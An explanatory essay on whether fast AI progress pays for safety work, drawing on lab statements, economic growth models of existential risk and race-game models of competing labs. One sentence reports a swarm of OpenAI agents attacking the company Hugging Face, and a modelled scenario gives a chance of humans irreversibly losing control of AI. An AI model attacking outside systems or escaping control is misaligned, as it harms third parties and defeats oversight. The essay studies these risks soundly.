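# Does rapid AI progress pay for its own safety work?

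## What the question asks

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. This work costs money because researchers need salaries and computing power, and governments need inspectors who understand the technology. Some of that money comes from the companies that build AI and from people who grew rich on it, which has led to a long dispute about the speed of AI progress. One camp argues that fast progress creates the wealth, public attention and institutions that later make AI safe. The other argues that the competition behind fast progress leads developers to neglect safety or address it too late.

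### What counts as safety spending

*Safety work* means research, testing, security and oversight meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. *Capability spending* is the money, computing power and staff used to make those systems more powerful. The *safety share* is safety spending divided by some total. That total must always be specified, because the share differs greatly depending on whether it is measured against a company's research computing or the whole industry's investment. A *frontier lab* is a company that builds the most capable general AI systems of its time.

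The line between safety research and capabilities research is unclear. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of purpose from the company that makes the Claude models, sorts the company's research into three areas. Capabilities research makes systems better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" checks whether those methods worked. The usual disagreement is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the ones they preferred. RLHF makes models behave better, but it also makes them much easier to sell. Anthropic counts it as safety research, while some people in the field don't.

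A lab's safety share depends on whether alignment capabilities count as safety work. If a lab uses 80 of its 100 units of research computing for capabilities, 15 for alignment capabilities and 5 for alignment science, it could honestly report a safety share of 20%, counting both kinds of alignment work, or 5%, counting only alignment science.

### The two claims

The *self-funding claim* is that rapid AI progress produces the money and institutions that later pay for its safety work. The strongest version of the claim doesn't rely on goodwill. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or leaks their files, so a lab that sells to them has to pay for better behaviour. Investors and early employees get rich, and some of them give money away. Voters see the systems at work and ask for rules, which a government with a bigger tax base can afford to enforce. Researchers get real systems to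 study. Some economists have modelled a version of this for whole societies, called a risk Kuznets curve, in which risk first rises with technology and then falls as people grow rich enough to buy more safety.

The *erosion claim* is that competition in rapid AI development reduces the safety effort each developer makes. This can happen even if no developer acts in bad faith. A lab that tests for three more months loses three months of sales and perhaps its lead. Most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so the lab does not count it in full. Economists call such damage an *externality*. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each lab does less safety work than all of them would choose if they could bind one another. The growth that funds safety work also makes winning more valuable, so the pressure to cut safety effort can increase just as budgets become large.

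A recent version comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed in July 2026. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". This is good testimony about the pressure, but it doesn't measure its effect on safety budgets.

Both claims can be true, because a lab's safety budget can grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been without rivals.

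### What people wrote in 2023, and what they say now

Neither of the best-known company statements from 2023 contains the claim that revenue will pay for safety. Anthropic argued that safety work requires access to large models, because its most serious worries might only arise in systems near human level and some safety methods only work on large models. It concluded that this required an institution able to build them. That implies a need for money, since, as Vox reported in July 2023, building such models takes a great deal of investment, and it is rather convenient for a company to believe that its safety research requires billions of dollars. Anthropic came closest to the self-funding claim when it remarked that if alignment research makes models more valuable, developers may have a reason to invest more in it. It also held part of the other claim, warning in the same document that rapid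 progress could set off competitive races that end with companies or nations deploying untrustworthy systems.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by its chief executive Sam Altman (2023), made a similar case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He also argued that releasing systems gradually would give policymakers and institutions time to adapt and regulate. He added a condition: "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". This amounts to a share test that OpenAI set for itself, but it compares amounts of progress, which nobody knows how to measure.

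The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, pointed out that this reasoning doesn't support going at full speed. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release each new system only after people had adapted to the last one and researchers had learned what they could from it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and it planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

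The bluntest opposition came the same year from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argues that for anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%, "speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad". The post argues against two defences of capability work: that somebody else would do it soon anyway, and that labs should draw out what existing systems can do now so that hidden, unused ability (an "overhang") does not surprise everyone later. It does not address funding directly, but it comes closest to the erosion claim when it observes that venture capital, prestige and publications all reward capabilities far more than alignment.

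The companies have since shifted their positions, though less than the headlines suggest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company's theory of change "remains the same today". He calls the theory a "race to the top", in which a lab that succeeds while behaving responsibly pulls its rivals towards the same practices. He also concedes that a lab in the lead speeds up the whole field. He has dropped the idea that investment in safety is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two months earlier, he calls for "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement" so that risk prevention can keep up. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

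Critics dispute how well the theory has worked. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and then pushing it. It is hard to check what impression they gave, but Anthropic's published statements from 2023 were more guarded. The company said it did not wish to speed up capabilities progress and had held back the first Claude, though it did not promise to stay behind the frontier.

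### From capability to lower risk

The self-funding claim depends on four steps, all of which must hold. AI capability brings revenue, wealth and attention. These lead to donations, company budgets, taxes and laws. Those lead to research and oversight, which then lower the risk.

The step from capability to money looks the strongest. By July 2023, Vox reported, Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion, and a leaked pitch deck showed that it wanted up to $5 billion more over two years. Three years later, Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for what could be record-breaking stock market listings, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. But wealth on paper is hard to give away, and OpenAI put off its listing in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, so concern about safety delayed one possible source of money for safety. Attention can also backfire. Alexander says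 the people worried about AI in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race, but Elon Musk then started one by founding OpenAI in the name of safety.

A lab that earns an extra billion dollars can spend it on safety or on computing power for the next model, and the next model is what brings in the following billion. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, his notes on the 2023 document, Andy Matuschak found that it did not discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate. Amodei has since come to a similar view. Quartz reports that his January 2026 essay identifies the trillions of dollars at stake as the "trap".

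Laws have a different problem, which is that they are slow to arrive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. In 2023 Alexander had described a more hopeful possibility, the "fire alarm" argument, in which a frightening but survivable incident makes everyone take the danger seriously. Something like this happened in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and his main rivals agreed with him within days of his essay, but President Trump did not. By November a White House accord encouraged outside evaluation, and Amodei was still sketching the law he wanted.

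Even if the budgets arrive, turning them into research takes people, organisations, ideas and access to frontier models. A field's *absorptive capacity* is how much money it can convert into useful work in a given time. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Vox that the main thing holding safety research back was the difficulty of running experiments on frontier models. Anthropic adds that ordinary customer access is not enough for studying a model's inner workings or retraining it. If they are right, a university team can be well funded and still be unable to do the most important experiments.

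Good research can also fail to lower the risk. Anthropic allows for a pessimistic scenario in which the problem is essentially unsolvable and safety research is useful only for proving this, so that people stop. Rivals may ignore what a careful lab publishes, another of Matuschak's complaints. Amodei answers that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then take an interest in it. This is plausible, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect is real but thinks Anthropic's standard is far too low and that its example also draws others into a race to superintelligence.

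Safety work can even speed up the thing it is supposed to tame. A commenter under the LessWrong post tried to put a size on this by multiplying three guesses:

- safety researchers are 1% to 10% as numerous as all AI researchers;
- their work advances capabilities about 10% as much as if they had worked on capabilities directly;
- a month of faster capabilities does about ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good.

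Multiplying the figures gives a side effect equal to 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work, which is tolerable. The commenter noted that other people would put the middle figure at 100% or even 1,000%, and at the top of that range the side effect can cancel the benefit.

### Four tests

"Does growth pay for safety?" has at least four answers. In an invented example, an industry spends 1 on safety and 100 on capability, and some years later spends 5 and 1,000. Absolute safety spending has grown fivefold, but safety's share of the combined budget has halved, from about 1% to about 0.5%.

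Whether total safety spending or spending relative to the industry's size matters more depends on the work. A lab only has to design a good test for dangerous biological knowledge once, so five times the money may buy a much better test however large the industry gets. But if there are ten times as many systems to monitor, a fivefold budget pays for only half as much monitoring of each one.

Timing also matters. If the extra 4 units arrive in year ten and the first system capable of causing a catastrophe arrives in year eight, the money comes too late to help with that system. So does independence, meaning whether the people spending the money can publish what they find, hold up a release or go to a regulator. If 4 of the 5 units sit inside labs whose executives can overrule their safety staff, the independent budget is still at most 1. Anthropic has tried to address this problem with a 2023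 plan to let trustees with no shares in the company elect most of its board, and a 2026 commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee.

### Whether growth pays, and whether to speed it up

Even if growth does fund safety, it doesn't follow that anyone should speed growth up. Suppose both budgets in the invented industry rise in a straight line, and danger arrives when yearly capability spending reaches 1,000. If that takes ten years, safety spending averages 3 a year and totals 30. If it takes five years, the yearly safety budget still reaches 5, but the total is only 15. Growth funds safety in both cases, but the faster path funds half as much safety work before the danger arrives.

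Part of the question is how much a given advance shortens the time left for safety work. The LessWrong post includes a curve on which a slight early advance brings catastrophe much closer, because progress compounds. A commenter objected that exponential growth doesn't have this effect. If capability grows in proportion to its current level (dC/dt = kC), a discovery worth six months of the whole field's work brings every later milestone forward by only six months.

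The best case for speed, made in another comment, is that progress now uses up easy gains and so slows progress later. Suppose speeding up loses the world a year now but returns a fraction r of a year later, nearer the danger, when a year of safety work is worth v times as much. Speeding up is then worthwhile if r × v is greater than 1. If it returns half a year and later years are worth double, the gain equals the loss. The same commenter expected safety investment to "increase greatly as the risks become more immediate", which is close to the self-funding claim. The commenter still judged that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

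The answer depends heavily on v, and the people involved remember 2023 differently. Amodei now writes that slowing down then would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of those models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The alignment researchers Alexander spoke to at the time told him they already had plenty of work to do on existing systems. One of them said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

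## Economic models in which growth raises spending on safety

### Why richer people pay more to stay alive

Economists who expect growth to pay for safety usually start with how people value their own lives. Charles Jones of Stanford University set out the argument in "Life and Growth" (2016). Suppose a person who consumes c in a year gets utility (an economist's measure of wellbeing) of u(c) = b − 1/c. The constant b stands for how good it is to be alive, and the −1/c makes each extra unit of consumption worth less than the one before. If b is 6, a year at c = 1 is worth 5 and a year at c = 2 is worth 5.5, but no amount of consumption can raise the value of a year above 6.

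The value of a year of life in units of consumption is its utility divided by the utility of one more unit of consumption, which is 1/c². This equals (b·c − 1) times annual consumption. At c = 1 a year is worth 5 times annual consumption, and at c = 2 it is worth 11 times, so doubling a person's consumption raises the value they place on a year from 5 to 22. As people get richer, extra money improves each year less, so it makes sense to spend more of it on living longer.

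The size of this effect depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma). The formula above uses γ = 2. With logarithmic utility, where γ = 1, doubling consumption adds only about 0.7 to the multiple. If γ is below 1, the multiple levels off and growth eventually stops making people more cautious.

Jones built this preference into a model of long-run growth. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), inventors in this model and a later one by Leopold Aschenbrenner choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and societies come to put safety ahead of growth. These results concern the safety people would want to buy, and leave open whether anyone can buy it on their behalf.

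### A planner who trades consumption for survival

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) applied the same logic to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or equally permanent ruin. With moderate assumptions, his model produced a risk Kuznets curve, in which risk rises and then falls as the economy grows. He also found that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research runs into diminishing returns.

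In that first version, the danger came from producing consumer goods. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology, regardless of what people consume, according to *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper "High risk, low reward". In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell, who had supervised the 2019 draft, and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model so that danger depends directly on the level of technology.

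In the model, the *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over all future time. A constant hazard rate, however small, makes X infinite, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. At 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37%, and it keeps falling after that. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

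Technology, A, sets the most that society could consume. A planner decides what fraction x of this to consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production method or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate δ is then:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant. A 1% rise in technology raises the hazard by α%, and a 1% cut in the share consumed lowers it by about β%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so without safety efforts, better technology always increases the danger. This assumption favors the pessimistic view. They also assume that β is greater than α, so a society could always reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. Without that assumption, no amount of wealth would prevent catastrophe unless consumption fell to zero. Finally, they set β above 1, so that safety efforts have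 diminishing returns.

The planner discounts the future and need not care much about distant generations. At first people are poor and the planner sacrifices nothing, so the hazard rate rises with technology. Eventually extra consumption matters so little, and the future is worth so much, that cutting risk becomes the better buy. From then on the hazard rate falls. If g is the growth rate of technology, the long-run rate of decline is:

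g · (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

In this formula, whether humanity can survive depends on the sign of γ − 1. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls exponentially and its total over time, X, is finite. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls too slowly for X to be finite, and if γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, which they take from the middle of the macroeconomic estimates.

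Their simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. With growth and the discount rate both at 2%, α = 1 and β = 2, risk peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. Under their formulas, the same values mean that the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, taking more than 170 years to halve. The share of potential output consumed shrinks by 1.2% a year, so the share spent on safety approaches 100%. Consumption still grows, but at 0.8% a year instead of 2%.

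The planner in this simulation spends nothing on safety until about 2049, because safety spending reduces risk so little at first. Giving up 1% of a year's consumption today would reduce a yearly risk of 0.1% by about 0.002 percentage points. With these settings, the whole future is worth at most about 300 years of today's consumption, so that reduction is worth at most 0.6% of a year's consumption, less than the 1% it costs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature unappealing and note that small changes to the hazard function remove it. The result still shows that the amount a planner should spend depends on how much risk the next dollar removes, as well as on whether the planner is rich enough to want safety.

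### Why faster growth can lower total risk

Suppose the world has to pass through two stages of technology before it becomes safe. Each stage lasts 40 years, and the yearly hazard of catastrophe is 0.1% in the first and 0.3% in the second. These hazards add up to 0.16, which gives about a 15% chance of catastrophe. If technology moves twice as fast, each stage lasts 20 years and the chance drops to about 8%. People alive in year 30 would face three times the yearly danger they would have faced on the slow path, and they might reasonably conclude that the acceleration was reckless, even though it nearly halved the total risk across both stages.

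The example depends on a safe final stage. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe eventually happens however fast technology advances. If technology stops in the first stage, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year forever.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the case for faster growth is stronger when a good planner sets safety policy. Faster growth brings forward the richer years in which society spends heavily on safety. Expecting a better future also makes survival today more valuable, so the planner may tighten policy before the extra growth arrives. The gains can still be modest, as in their simulation, where jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

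A boom doesn't have this effect if technology runs ahead of its old path for a few years and then returns to it before the planner has started spending on safety. Society then faces the extra danger and still goes through every risky stage.

Timescale is a bigger obstacle to applying the model to AI. In the 2019 thread, a commenter, riceissa, pointed out that Aschenbrenner's graphs covered hundreds of years, while people worried about AI mostly discussed the next 20 to 100. Over the first century of the accelerated scenario, risk appeared to rise. Another commenter, Alex HT, replied that different settings could shorten the curve to decades, but accepted the main point that if AI comes within 50 to 100 years, "the long-term benefits never materialise".

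A society could also reach a bigger safety budget without waiting for growth, by coming to care more about its future. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a cut in the planner's discount rate has a similar effect on policy to a proportional, permanent rise in the level of technology, which takes about 35 years to double at 2% growth.

### Risk from each new step

The danger discussed so far comes from existing technology, such as nuclear weapons in their silos. Economists in this debate call it *state risk*, and spending less time in dangerous states reduces it. *Transition risk* comes from taking the next step, such as running a new kind of experiment or switching on an AI system that nobody understands. Jones's 2016 work includes a "Russian roulette" model of transition risk, in which each new technology is another pull of the trigger. Developing the same technologies faster makes these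 risks occur sooner but doesn't change the total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the years needed for the same progress, so total risk stays the same, as in Jones's roulette. If ζ is above 1, faster progress makes each step riskier and so raises total risk.

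Under good policy, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1) once the planner is spending on safety, and a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below it. With the simulation's values the higher threshold is 5, so doubling the pace would do net harm only if it multiplied the yearly danger by more than 32, before any safety response. The threshold is this high partly because of the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases but not of protective equipment, which every laboratory needs for itself, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model overstates the savings. The higher threshold also applies only after safety spending has begun, which is a generation away in the simulation.

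Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state the result more carefully in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, where they say that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth can bring both more consumption and less total risk, but beyond it society has to choose between the two.

An invented example shows how an intermediate speed can minimize total risk. Suppose existing dangers add 1 unit of risk a year, and moving at speed g adds another g² units a year. A fixed stretch of progress takes 1/g years, so the total risk is 1/g + g. This is lowest at g = 1, where it equals 2. At half or double that speed, it is 2.5.

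2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes the passage saying that the safest growth rate is positive whenever any state risk exists, then concludes that slowing down usually makes civilisational failure more likely. This doesn't follow, because a positive safest rate rules out stopping forever, but a society growing at g = 2 in the example would still be safer if it slowed down.

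Which side of the optimum AI is on depends on how dangerous it is to wait. In 2020 Trammell guessed in the forum thread that if the current hazard was 1% per century, most of it probably came from existing things such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, so ending growth might lower it to about 0.8%. At 1% a century, a year of waiting adds 0.01 percentage points of risk. If the arrival of very powerful AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, a year's delay offsets that added risk by lowering the chance to 9.99%. Even at the 0.1% a year in the later simulation, lowering it to 9.9% is enough. For anyone who puts AI risk that high, waiting adds very little risk by comparison, and the value of a delay depends on whether the year would be used to make AI safer.

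### How much AI risk to accept, and how much to pay

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Jones addresses AI directly and asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. As in his roulette model, the speed of progress doesn't change the total risk, so the decision is when to stop.

How much AI risk is worth accepting depends on how fast the value of life rises with consumption. As an illustrative example, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, and can be switched off at any time without losing the gains. Continuing is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times annual consumption (the growth rate divided by the risk). With the utility function u(c) = 6 − 1/c, a year of life is initially worth 5 times annual consumption, and this multiple reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 83%. Society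 should therefore run the AI for about six years and accept a total extinction risk of about 6%. With logarithmic utility and the same starting multiple, consumption has to grow 148-fold before the multiple reaches 10, which takes 50 years and carries a 39% chance of extinction.

With the same AI and the same initial value of life, changing only the curvature of the utility function moves the acceptable risk from 6% to 39%. Under the first formula, a society that starts at c = 2, where the multiple is already 11, shouldn't run the AI at all. In this sense the model supports part of the self-funding claim, because richer people should accept less risk from AI, but it gives no reason to think that getting rich through the dangerous technology itself is wise.

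*AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article in favour of faster progress, fairly summarises Jones's conclusion that people who dislike risk should be very cautious about AI that only makes them richer, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the gamble. In the first formula, utility can rise from 5 to at most 6, so no fortune is worth more than a one-in-six chance of extinction. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. If it doubled everyone's remaining years at the same standard of living, the break-even chance of extinction would rise to one in two, leaving discounting aside, because the limit on utility from extra money doesn't apply to extra years.

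Jones's 2025 paper is about how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. The value-of-life figures used above allow a rough estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set a year of life at 4 times annual consumption and cite an estimate of about 5 for the United States in 2019. Someone with 40 years left would then value their life at 160 to 200 years of consumption. Removing a one-percentage-point chance of death from AI would be worth 1.6 to 2 years of consumption, or 16% to 20% of consumption every year for a decade. Removing a tenth of a point would be worth 1.6% to 2% a year over the same period. These estimates cover only people alive now, and giving weight to later generations would raise them.

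The right safety budget changes in direct proportion to how much risk the spending removes. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this effect for safety research. Any precise recommendation about the budget is therefore uncertain, including a recommendation to spend little.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety, and that current global efforts are insufficient. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020, or roughly a millionth of world output. They think the true figure is probably much higher, because the estimate leaves out consumption lost to regulation and spending that also guards against smaller disasters. But it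 would have to be ten thousand times higher to reach even 1% of world output, and a fuller count is unlikely to raise it that much.

### A single planner and a world of rivals

The most damaging objection to the Kuznets argument came from Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk. Another user quoted his comment in the 2019 thread. The model treats safety policy as one collective decision by people weighing consumption against danger, which Shulman thought was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He suggested that if humanity made decisions this way, it would own no nuclear arsenals, spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs, and have prepared well enough after earlier coronaviruses to stop COVID-19.

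Part of Shulman's complaint is about externalities. A country with a quarter of the world's people pays the full cost of its safety spending but gets only about a quarter of the benefit, so it spends much less than would be best for the world as a whole. A company gets a far smaller share of the benefit. Shulman also argued that fear of falling behind, or of being conquered, can motivate spending on dangerous technology no matter how high consumption is. A single planner spends more on safety as it gets richer, but two rivals that get richer can also spend more on racing each other. Working out which effect is larger requires strategic models of competing labs.

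I find no answer to this in the Kuznets models, because their result depends on the planner. Shulman conceded that if the world solved its coordination problems, it could have both very low risk and high consumption. On his account, the shortage is of coordination rather than money.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their conclusion. In their example, safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, so the yearly hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. This is a pure case of policy lag, since safety measures take the same number of years to arrive however fast technology advances.

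They reply that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer, safer society sooner. Critics would find it hard to show such a failure over centuries, because governments have time to learn, but an ordinary delay in legislation could be severe enough over the few years in which AI might become dangerous. They also say their argument doesn't support opposition to heavy regulation of AI, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation closer. They concede that when acceleration adds danger directly, through transition risk, its overall effect is ambiguous.

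### When AI speeds up by itself

The case for acceleration in *Existential Risk and Growth* is about speeding up progress across the whole economy, so that vaccines, disease detection and AI all arrive sooner. *Faster, please!* presents it under a headline calling AI acceleration the solution to AI risk, but speeding up AI alone is a different proposal. If AI moves faster and everything that protects people from it develops at the same pace as before, the situation is closer to the calendar example than to the main result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that speeding up protective technologies while discouraging dangerous ones may well do more for safety than changing the speed of everything.

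In the 2019 thread, riceissa relayed two reasons to expect AI to be unbalanced in this way. Wei Dai had argued that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and was receiving less effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. If so, more money and chips would help unsafe AGI more than safe AGI. Alex HT answered that safety depends on the resources people put into it, so extra time may do little for a society that is poor and reckless. This is a reasonable defence of growth in general, but it is weaker for AI today, because the companies are rich and the scarce resource may be time.

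Gan's model covers only AI. A lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, while a regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Gan takes the numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates from data. In the model, a lab at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control.

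Safety research must cut the final system's hazard by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings, to keep it under the ceiling. Each halving takes about 2.9 months when all computing power goes to safety, so the work needs at least 17 of the 30 months in the regulator's timetable. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the timetable, however rich the lab is.

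Gan proposes putting all computing power into safety first and then repeating the full-speed path. Computing power in the scenario quadruples every year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the same research path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use some of the difference for more safety work. In a version that puts all the spare computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, even at the lowest productivity for which the policy meets both promises. Customers lose 13% of the value of the lab's services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. Growth does provide more computing power for safety in this model, but only if the lab waits for that growth.

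## Race models and experiments on competition and safety

### Two labs and one prize

Carl Shulman criticized the Kuznets models for leaving out rivals. A hypothetical game illustrates the difference rivals make. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100. Each can develop its AI safely or fast, and a disaster would destroy the prize for both.

If both labs are safe, each has an even chance of winning and the chance of disaster is 10%, so each can expect 45. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 30%, so the fast lab can expect 56 and the safe lab 14. If both are fast, each again has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is 50%, so each can expect 25.

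| A lab's expected winnings | Rival is safe | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is safe | 45 | 14 |
| Lab is fast | 56 | 25 |

Each lab does better by going fast whatever the other does, getting 56 instead of 45 if the other lab doesn't go fast and 25 instead of 14 if it does. So both go fast and expect 25 each, even though neither has misjudged the danger and both would prefer the 45 they could expect if neither went fast. A bigger prize doesn't help, since doubling it doubles every number in the table and going fast is still the better choice.

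If a single fast lab raises the chance of disaster to 45% instead of 30%, the fast lab can expect only 44 and its safe rival 11. A lab now does slightly better by staying safe if it expects its rival to be safe (45 against 44), but it still does better by going fast if it expects its rival to be fast (25 against 11). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the labs can get stuck either both safe or both fast. The added danger has made mutual restraint possible, but with these numbers a lab should stay safe only if it is more than 93% sure that its rival will too.

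Wealth can make labs more careful if a disaster would also destroy what they already own. If each lab in the first table also has an existing business worth 60, staying safe is worth 99 against a safe rival and going fast is worth 98. Against a fast rival, the figures are 56 and 55. Staying safe is better by one point in both cases. But if the prize doubles to 200 while the existing businesses stay the same size, going fast is the better reply again. In this game, getting richer makes a lab more careful only if its existing business grows relative to the next prize, so a lab that expects its next system to be worth far more than everything it sells today has little reason to become cautious.

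### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0, which makes disaster certain if that team wins, and 1, which makes disaster impossible if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster.

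The model also includes *enmity*, e, which is how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. If winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, the winner's expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the runner-up can still win by choosing a safety level slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s and the enmity between teams is e, winning this way gives the runner-up a payoff of about s − 0.2, while losing gives it (1 − e)s. It therefore undercuts the leader whenever e × s is greater than 0.2. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety level at or below 0.2/e. At an enmity of 0.5, the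 highest safety level it can choose is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster is 80%, and at 0.2 or below the leader can be completely safe and still win.

To get an average risk, the model gives each of n teams a random capability between zero and μ. The average lead is then μ/(n + 1), and as long as μ is no larger than e, the average chance of disaster is:

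1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

A longer formula covers larger values of μ. The table starts with two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 1, and changes one thing at a time.

| Setting | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two teams that know everyone's capability | 83% |
| Five teams | 92% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 67% |
| Maximum capability raised to 2 | 42% |
| Two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own | 75% |

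These percentages depend much too heavily on the set-up to serve as forecasts, but the directions of the effects make sense. With more teams, someone is usually close behind the leader. Less enmity makes losing easier to accept. When the maximum capability is higher, skill decides more races, so being careful reduces a team's chance of winning by less.

The last row looks odd because people usually expect more information to help, and *Racing to the precipice* describes the result as surprising. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows that a little more safety would lose the race, whereas a team that knows nothing can only guess whether cutting safety will change who wins. This result concerns information about capability, though, and knowing that a rival has kept a safety promise could have the opposite effect.

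In this model, the effect of growth on safety depends on whether it widens the gaps in capability between teams. If every team gains the same amount of capability, the gaps don't change, so the leader is no safer than before, however capable the teams become. If growth doubles every team's capability, the gaps double too, and the leader can put more into safety and still win.

AI wealth can still lower the risk if the teams agree beforehand to give some of it away. Bova and colleagues added a "windfall clause", under which the winner must donate part of its profits to good causes. In the two-team setting with full information, the chance of disaster falls from 83% to 70% if the teams pledge half the prize to causes they value 80% as much as winning the money themselves. The pledge lowers the risk before anyone donates, because a team that loses still gets something it values.

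Pledging the whole prize removes the reason to race and makes full safety possible. Without a pledge, each team in the example can expect only about 8% of the prize, so it would be better off giving everything away if it valued the donations at more than that. Making the pledge binding is difficult. Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed, but they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

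### When customers, courts and regulators reward safety

Many industries reward companies for getting to market first without producing a race to the bottom. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask why drug companies, for example, don't compete by skipping safety work. They think the most likely explanation is that customers, liability law and regulators have made companies in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

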